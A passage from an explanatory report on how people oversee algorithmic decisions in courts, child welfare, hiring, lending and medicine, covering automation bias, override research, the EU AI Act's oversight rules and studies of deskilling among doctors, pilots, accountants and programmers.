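The Utah judges may have had reason to be harsher than the PSA in some cases. In the group without the PSA, the rearrest rate within two years was 9.8% among people whom both the judge and the PSA would release. It was 14.0% among people whom the PSA would release but for whom the judge set cash bail, even though they could not be rearrested during any time they spent in jail. These raw figures are only suggestive because, as Imai and colleagues point out, they do not show what would have happened if the judge had decided differently, and cash bail may itself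 make some people more likely to reoffend.

### Which defendants judges treat as exceptions

Because judges often depart from scores, it matters which defendants benefit when they do. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the Dane County trial, found suggestive evidence that seeing the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the PSA rated as risky. This widened an existing gap between men and women, although gender is not one of the PSA's inputs. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

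In Virginia, judges see a risk score when sentencing people for some felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but often made exceptions for young defendants, whom the score rates as high risk. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety.

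These exceptions would count as algorithm aversion if sentences were meant only to prevent crime. Many judges also consider young people less culpable, and a recidivism score does not measure culpability, so a judge can accept the prediction and still have a good reason to reject the sentence that goes with it.

A 2011 Kentucky law made release without a financial bond the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could overrule this default. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation made judges more likely to decide leniently in borderline cases. It suggests that judges have less to fear if a released defendant commits a crime, because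 they can point to the recommendation.

Judges also differ in how well they use their discretion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes how Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied overrides using the random assignment of cases to judges. They found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The average effect of overrides therefore may not reveal that a small group of judges improves on the algorithm.

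### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

Few field studies can identify advice that was definitely wrong when people received it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software shows them a risk score for each report. A technical fault had caused it to miscalculate some scores, and the researchers could later compare the scores shown with the scores the software should have produced.

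*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family and the allegation. On average, they resisted automation bias in real decisions.

This is strong evidence that deference is not inevitable, although it comes from one county. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured errors against the intended score, so their study does not cover mistakes in the model itself. Screeners may find it harder to catch a correctly calculated score that is wrong about a particular family than a miscalculated score, which the rest of the file may plainly contradict.

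### Deference, selective use and aversion

People most clearly defer to algorithms when they have little basis for choosing between cases and nothing to lose by accepting the machine's choice, as in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. People also defer when their employer requires it, and judges do so when it protects them from blame. The European professionals showed the clearest aversion to algorithms. They received no feedback and could not tell that the software's grades would have earned them more money.

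Judges mostly use scores selectively. Their decisions move a few percentage points towards the recommendation, but they still make many exceptions, which may reflect prejudice, or information or aims that the score leaves out. The child-welfare screeners were selective in a more useful way, because they rejected wrong scores more often than correct ones.

None of these studies establishes that recruiters, loan officers or judges commonly follow a machine against evidence they could have used. The most direct evidence that people do this still comes from simulations of flying, prescribing and fault-finding. However, the judges and screeners in the field studies had to decide each case, and most had a file to read. The ICO's manager only glances at red-rated candidates. None of these trials reproduced those conditions, and deference could be much more common under them.

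## Whether human review can be made effective

Organisations often defend an algorithmic decision system by saying that a person checks its output. In hiring, for example, a recruiter is expected to notice when the software wrongly rejects an applicant and correct the decision. For this to work, the recruiter must be able to recognise mistakes, have the time and information to look for them, and be willing to overrule the software. The recruiter must also correct more mistakes than they introduce by overruling correct decisions.

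A simple inequality expresses this last condition. Suppose software makes a yes-or-no decision and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer overrules a share *c* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer overrules fewer than about 2.6% of the correct outputs. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.5%. More accurate software is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on. An organisation might still accept more errors overall if review prevented the most harmful ones, such as wrongful detentions.

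### Noticing a wrong grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on grading mistakes that were easy to see. Each teacher reviewed a student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was too harsh for exercises with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with only one, which deserved a 2; each teacher saw one of these two versions. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposal came from a colleague or from an AI system.

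The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade. A teacher who accepted the proposal unchanged would have been 3 points away.

| Proposed grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less fully when the grades were labelled as proposed by AI rather than by a human. The difference was 0.2 points in the raw averages. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, it was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades.

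The teachers had the list of right and wrong answers in front of them, so this is evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, but the effect is small. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, so most of the failure had nothing to do with AI. They may have anchored on the proposed grade or been reluctant to overrule anyone by much.

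Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after choosing a grade. On average they also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when it was harsh.

A rejected job or loan application resembles a harsh grade. If recruiters and loan officers respond as the teachers did, they will be more reluctant to correct software than to correct a colleague when the mistake hurts the applicant. The experiment only suggests this, because each teacher graded one exercise in a survey, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity.

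### Noticing that a system has failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a system that has worked well begins to fail. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from a simulated AI system, which the researchers described as 96% accurate. The system was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

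Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI's advice on the last ten was all wrong, so participants did reject some of it. Half of the participants also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly, so tiredness does not explain the fall. These participants also lost confidence in their first answers, even though the answers were about as accurate as before.

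Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but it may not help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When a later suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists went from rating about 80% of mammograms correctly to 20%, and the most experienced went from 82% to 46%.

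The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who could compare a score with the rest of the file, were better at resisting wrong scores. The radiologists and the heart-sound participants had little evidence besides the image or recording that the AI had supposedly analysed.

### Time, information and authority

Even a capable reviewer needs enough time for each case. The ICO's manager only glanced at red-rated candidates, and would have even less time for each if the number of applications grew. Reviewers also have more to contribute when they know something the software does not. Some of the companies using Credit2B had such knowledge, but the Joint Research Centre's professionals did not.

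Reviewers' willingness to overrule the software depends partly on what the organisation allows and who gets the blame for a mistake. An employer can change these conditions by giving reviewers more time, showing them the full file and protecting those who overrule the software in good faith, but teaching them to recognise wrong outputs is harder.

### Overruling the software when it is right

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. It reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where participants chose between fixed options,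 as recruiters and judges do.

Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, for example, people classified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and the combination scored 69%. Human review therefore seems to improve accuracy most when people are already better than the software, which is also when there is least reason to rely on it.

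The heart-sound participants also did worse than the AI would have done alone. On the first ten recordings, the AI was wrong 10% of the time and participants almost 19% of the time. Even if they missed all its mistakes, they must have overruled it when it was right in at least 8% of cases.

Specialists can also fail to act on correct AI output. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a trial of AI support for diagnosing a narrowed heart valve, the AI flagged every severe case. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the AI, and only slightly fewer when they could see its output.

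Despite these results, working with AI can be better than working without it. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a study of doctors classifying deposits in neck arteries, found that AI reduced the most common error among junior doctors from 88 cases to 21. It also turned 33 of their 800 readings from right to wrong. That is worthwhile if the alternative is an unaided junior doctor, but the doctor may still miss the AI's mistakes.

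### Systems that are reliable but imperfect

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human control is most likely to fail when a system is reliable but imperfect. They call this the control problem. A person who supervises software that is nearly always right comes to assume it is infallible and stops checking. Someone supervising software that often fails stays alert, and software that is close to perfect does not need an alert supervisor.

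Zerilli and colleagues draw on decades of research on pilots, drivers and plant operators. They conclude that no training or warning can remove the tendency, so organisations have to work around it. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend either waiting until software is considerably better than a skilled person, or giving it only the parts of a task that it does almost perfectly and having people do the rest instead of monitoring it. In some cases they also accept obviously imperfect tools that provide information people lack, because users are more likely to treat such tools with caution.

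In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles around two million injury claims a year, planned to divide the work in this way. Its software could accept straightforward claims but not decline any. Claims it did not accept went to staff, so none could be refused without human review.

The heart-sound experiment suggests that people's alertness to a system's errors depends more on how reliable they expect it to be than on how reliable it is. Participants still followed some of the AI's advice when it was right only half the time or less, probably because the researchers had told them it was 96% accurate.

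More reliable software can lead to fewer bad decisions despite the control problem. Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and an alert reviewer catches 60, leaving 40. A better system makes 20 mistakes in the same cases and a complacent reviewer catches only four, leaving 16. The second reviewer catches far fewer mistakes, but fewer people receive a wrong decision. The better system would do more harm only if its remaining mistakes were much more serious.

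### Asking for a judgement first

If people anchor on an AI's answer, one remedy is to make them decide before they see it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that it can reduce over-reliance.

Forming an independent view first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and these were the participants whose unaided accuracy held steady. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. All of the AI's advice on those recordings was wrong, so each time someone switched to its answer, they gave up a correct one.

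### Warnings and accountability

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two simpler remedies on 93 people, mostly students, using a simulated hiring dashboard. In each of two tasks, participants chose five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The researchers warned one group that such systems can make errors and advised them to check all the relevant information. They told another group that it was legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about its reasoning.

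In the first task, participants given the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, while the control group opened eight. The warned participants did not choose significantly better applicants in either task, but they rated their decisions more highly. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on how much participants checked or whom they chose.

The control group already picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, but this may only mean that careful people do both. The warning's effect on self-ratings is a concern because the warning could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

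Kupfer and colleagues cite evidence that accountability has worked elsewhere: in a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias. They also mention research suggesting that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they answer for its outcome. Adding a second person seems less promising, since two-person crews in another simulation were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

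### Explanations, confidence displays and feedback

Many systems show an explanation or a confidence score with their output. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same research and found a possible reason. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people given explanations did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), although the range of plausible values included zero. Explanations may help only if people can learn when to believe them. The evidence is correlational, because none of the experiments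 randomly varied whether participants received feedback.

Recruiters, lenders and judges are badly placed to benefit from this because their own decisions determine which outcomes they see, which is known as the selective labels problem. A lender doesn't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid its loan, and it may wait years to learn whether the borrowers it accepted will repay.

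Feedback may not be enough even when people get it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

### Deliberate test errors

An employer could give reviewers feedback by planting known mistakes among real cases and telling them which ones they missed. Zerilli and colleagues call these "catch trials" and consider them promising, but say they need more research. Kupfer and colleagues cite some related evidence from simulations of industrial processes, in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards.

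Catch trials would also show an employer what share of the planted mistakes its reviewers catch. Employers need to know how often reviewers overrule correct outputs as well, because reviewers who expect planted mistakes may become too suspicious. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, and the employer would have to correct any that reviewers missed before they affected an applicant.

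### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most software for recruitment, for assessing people's creditworthiness and for predicting recidivism. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, which the article calls automation bias.

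Article 14 does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much on its own, since Kupfer's participants checked more after a warning but chose no better. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of Article 14, argues that the provision's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but even a competent overseer may have too many files to review properly.

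None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for hiring, lending and recidivism software in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

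### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as the policies require. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm, because a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and allows the agency and its supplier to avoid blame. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system.

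Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on human oversight alone, since it also sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management. They can add that people sometimes do catch errors, as the Allegheny County screeners did, and that many experiments give participants no chance to learn. These are good reasons to keep human review where it works. But they do not meet Green's demand for evidence, because success in one county's child-welfare office is weak evidence that a recruiter with hundreds of applications to read would also catch errors.

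That evidence is hard to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper on enforcing Article 14, explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: people using the AI should outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than people without it. An employer could test its recruiters against both by giving them applications with known qualifications, planting errors in the AI's scores, and having some recruiters work without the scores. Participants in the heart-sound study would have missed the first standard while the AI was working well, and the second once it began to fail.

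## How people lose skills, or never acquire them, when machines do the work

A reviewer can catch an algorithm's mistakes only if they can judge the case themselves. Recruiters, loan officers and judges learned to do this by deciding cases, and software now scores or sorts many of the cases they would have learned from.

### Lost skills, missing skills and simpler jobs

Skill atrophy is the decline of a skill a person once had, because a machine now does the work that kept it in use. To show this, researchers need to test the same people without the machine, both before they start using it and after a period of use. They also need a comparison group that never used the machine, because performance can change for other reasons.

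A newcomer who has always worked with the machine may never acquire the skill. Such a person has no skill to lose, so testing them before and after they use the machine would miss the problem. A better method is to assign learners at random to train with or without the machine, then test them all without it.

An employer can also redesign a job so that it needs less skill. At the German banks described earlier, front-desk employees mostly act on a traffic light, but an adviser who moves into that job may still be able to assess a borrower. This kind of change shows in the job itself, for example in the training the bank requires and how often employees use their own judgement. A simpler job can later cause the other two problems, because existing staff get less practice and the bank may start hiring people who never had the skill. "Deskilling" usually means a loss of skill across an occupation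 from any of these causes, although medical researchers also use the word for individual doctors' loss of skill.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of how people use AI at work come mostly from people who already have the relevant skill, and do not show whether anyone's knowledge has changed. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but their participants are mostly students and beginners, and the experiments do not follow people through years on the job.

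### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge made the best-known argument about automation and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

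An operator who mostly watches an automatic system gets little practice at controlling the process. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so after years of watching, an expert may control the process like a beginner. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

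The operator of an automated plant has to take over when something is wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal operation. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also may not know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for this.

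Monitoring an automated system also requires skill, because the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. She also pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

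In the early 1980s, former manual operators ran many automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge's argument applies to office work only where automation leaves people with rare, difficult cases. A risk analyst at a German bank receives the yellow files, which the software marks as doubtful, and so practises regularly on hard cases. A hiring manager who interviews only the highest-scoring applicants is closer to the operator she describes, because they get no practice at recognising a good candidate whom the software has scored badly. She also does not measure how quickly such skills fade.

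### Doctors who went back to working without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

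Four Polish centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

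The study had no comparison centres without AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the earlier rate of 28.4% without it. Skill loss could explain this if the AI only partly made up for it, but so could a change in the patients.

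Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the centres as a group had begun with an unusually good three months.

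Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. They also dismiss the idea that the doctors changed for unrelated reasons, because people this experienced were unlikely to change much in such a short time. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. A lapse in attention could harm patients just as much, but doctors might recover from it more quickly.

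Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of AI. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas in the Polish study and polyps of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian one.

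| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement is mostly because three of them with below-average detection rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase. The study was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much.

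The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), lasted three years at a single Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Before the centre introduced AI, some doctors found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations. These doctors later improved in the rooms without AI, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the results reassuring but noted that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that study included only experienced ones.

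A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes the reassuring interpretation. It points out that doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas in the group without AI, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, a steady detection rate could hide worse performance on the growths that matter most, though this would be a harm of using AI rather than a loss of skill. The study was not randomised, so the rooms without AI may have had more patients with advanced disease.

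*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning mentioned earlier, treats the Polish result as a single-study signal that still needs testing. The Norwegian and Japanese results are another reason to be cautious about it.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than these doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

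The researchers did not know how well the same pilots would have performed years earlier, so the study does not prove that their skills had declined. But it suggests that judgement may be more vulnerable than the physical skills Bainbridge described first. This matters for hiring, lending and sentencing, which depend almost entirely on judgement.

The closest case to these occupations is an accounting firm described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023). Its staff had relied for years on software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. As they relied on it more, they paid less attention to how the work was done and became less able to assess the results. Neither the staff nor their managers noticed the loss until the firm stopped using the software and the accountants had to do the work themselves. The study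 covers one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants beforehand, so it shows how skill loss can develop but not how common or large it is.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the clearest experiment on skills that people never acquire. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

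The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than those who had not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to review the assistant's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

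Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
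| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Using AI may therefore do little harm to learning if people still try to understand the work. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more capable or more curious.

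The experiment has other limitations. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not show whether the AI group would have caught up as it gained experience. The researchers had told participants to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to hand the work to the AI. More than half had been coding for at least seven years and were new only to the library.

Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which do more of the work on their own, to reduce learning further. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of such agents, reports that they improve productivity but harm understanding.

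Interviews suggest that junior developers who use AI might also miss out on learning from senior colleagues. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, although they still asked about business rules and system design. Most participants also said that they learned less deeply through AI than by reading documentation and working through errors. These are the developers' own impressions, and the interviews did not test what they knew.

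The effect on beginners seems to vary. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) summarises research in which novices worked faster with AI, and not all of them learned less. Some used the generated code to help them understand the task, while others came to depend on it and later did worse without it.

The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that AI may be a crutch for trainees, hiding their lack of skill until the AI is taken away. In the table of colonoscopy results, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found far more polyps with AI, so a supervisor who looked only at those results would have overestimated what they could do alone. After these doctors stopped using AI, they did no worse than before they started. But the study did not include similar doctors who trained without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved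 without it.

### Recruiters, loan officers and judges

These studies involve doctors, pilots, accountants and programmers, so we can only infer that their findings apply to hiring, lending and courts. The inference is weakest for judges, because they still decide every case, even with a risk score in the file. Front-desk bank staff who follow a traffic-light rating have less reason to think about each borrower, and recruiters who rarely open low-scoring applications lose practice at reading them.

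Researchers could look for direct evidence on skill loss at the Chinese small-business lender described earlier, which brought loan officers back after more than two years of decisions by AI alone. They could give returning officers old applications to assess without AI, and compare the results with the same officers' decisions from before AI took over. The officers added to profits after they came back, but they were working with AI recommendations, so this does not show how much of their own skill they had kept.

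Some of the skill people fear losing may never have existed. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Recruiters and lenders get little feedback about the people they reject, and even the counsellors in Sarbin's 1943 study did slightly worse than a simple equation. If software predicts better than the people it replaces, losing their ability to make average predictions does not matter much.

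Recognising exceptions is a different skill. The German adviser who described the man with severance pay had it, but an employee who had only ever followed the traffic light might not have questioned the system's rating.

### Why not treat it like a calculator?

Many people can no longer do long division, and this does little harm because calculators are dependable. The same may be true of assessing loan applications once the software is good enough, but that depends on how the software fails, who would notice, and what they could do about it.

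The simplest case in which lost skill matters is an outage. Suppose experienced staff working alone make mistakes in 10% of cases, the software makes them in 5%, and after years of relying on it, staff working alone would make them in 15%. If the software is unavailable for 100 of 10,000 cases, the loss of skill adds only five mistakes.

Mistakes the software makes while it seems to be working normally are a bigger problem. It makes 495 mistakes in the other 9,900 cases. Reviewers who catch 40% of them leave 297, while those who have lost their skill and catch only 10% leave about 446. If neither group overrules correct outputs, lost skill adds about 149 mistakes, roughly 30 times as many as it adds during the outage.

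These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that skilled reviewers catch a substantial share of errors. Experiments described earlier suggest that they often don't. Where reviewers were already catching almost nothing, losing their skill makes little difference to how many errors are caught, and the organisation needs another way to find mistakes.

Anyone can check a calculator's answer by repeating the sum on another device, and the right answer doesn't change from year to year. Some remaining skill still helps calculator users, who tend to notice when a result is ten times too large. An employer that screens applicants with software has no similar way to find out which rejected applicants would have done well, and the software may become less accurate as jobs and applicants change. The employer could have a few specialists check a random sample of rejections instead of expecting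 every recruiter to stay skilled, but those specialists would still need practice at judging applications without the software.

Someone must also be able to take over when an automated system fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An employer that discovers a fault can often delay hiring for a few weeks, and a lender can stop accepting applications, although both would lose business. A court cannot put off decisions about people in custody for long, so it needs judges who can make them without an automated score.

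### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. She noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her paper did not test these proposals.

The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence about how much practice preserves skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, so if AI caused the decline, that much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese centre also had AI in only half of its rooms, and its doctors' performance did not decline. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after a whole phase with AI. None of these studies randomly varied how much doctors practised, so they cannot show how much practice is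 enough. The pilots in the simulator study had kept their manual control despite little practice, but their difficulty with navigation suggests that occasional hand-flying may not preserve every skill that matters.

An employer could withhold AI from newcomers until they reach a certain standard, or require them to explain what it has produced. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* argues that whether AI helps or harms learning depends more on how teaching is organised than on access to AI. The scores of the programmers who asked for explanations are consistent with this, but a proper test would assign people to ask for explanations.

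Recruiters and loan officers would also need to learn whether their practice decisions were right. Reading applications without seeing the software's scores gives them practice but no feedback, and comparing their choices with the software's shows only whether the two agree. A bank can give better feedback by using old loans whose outcomes it knows, though these exclude everyone it refused. Using old cases also avoids the harm that practice on live ones can cause applicants. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and staff working alone are wrong in 10%, having staff decide 1,000 live applications without it would cause about 50 extra mistakes.

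## How shared algorithms make decisions alike

Staff who can no longer judge a case for themselves depend on the software their employer has bought, and many employers buy from the same few companies. When one recruiter misjudges an applicant, the next may see the application differently, but this is less likely if both employers use the same software.

### Monoculture, homogenisation and systemic rejection

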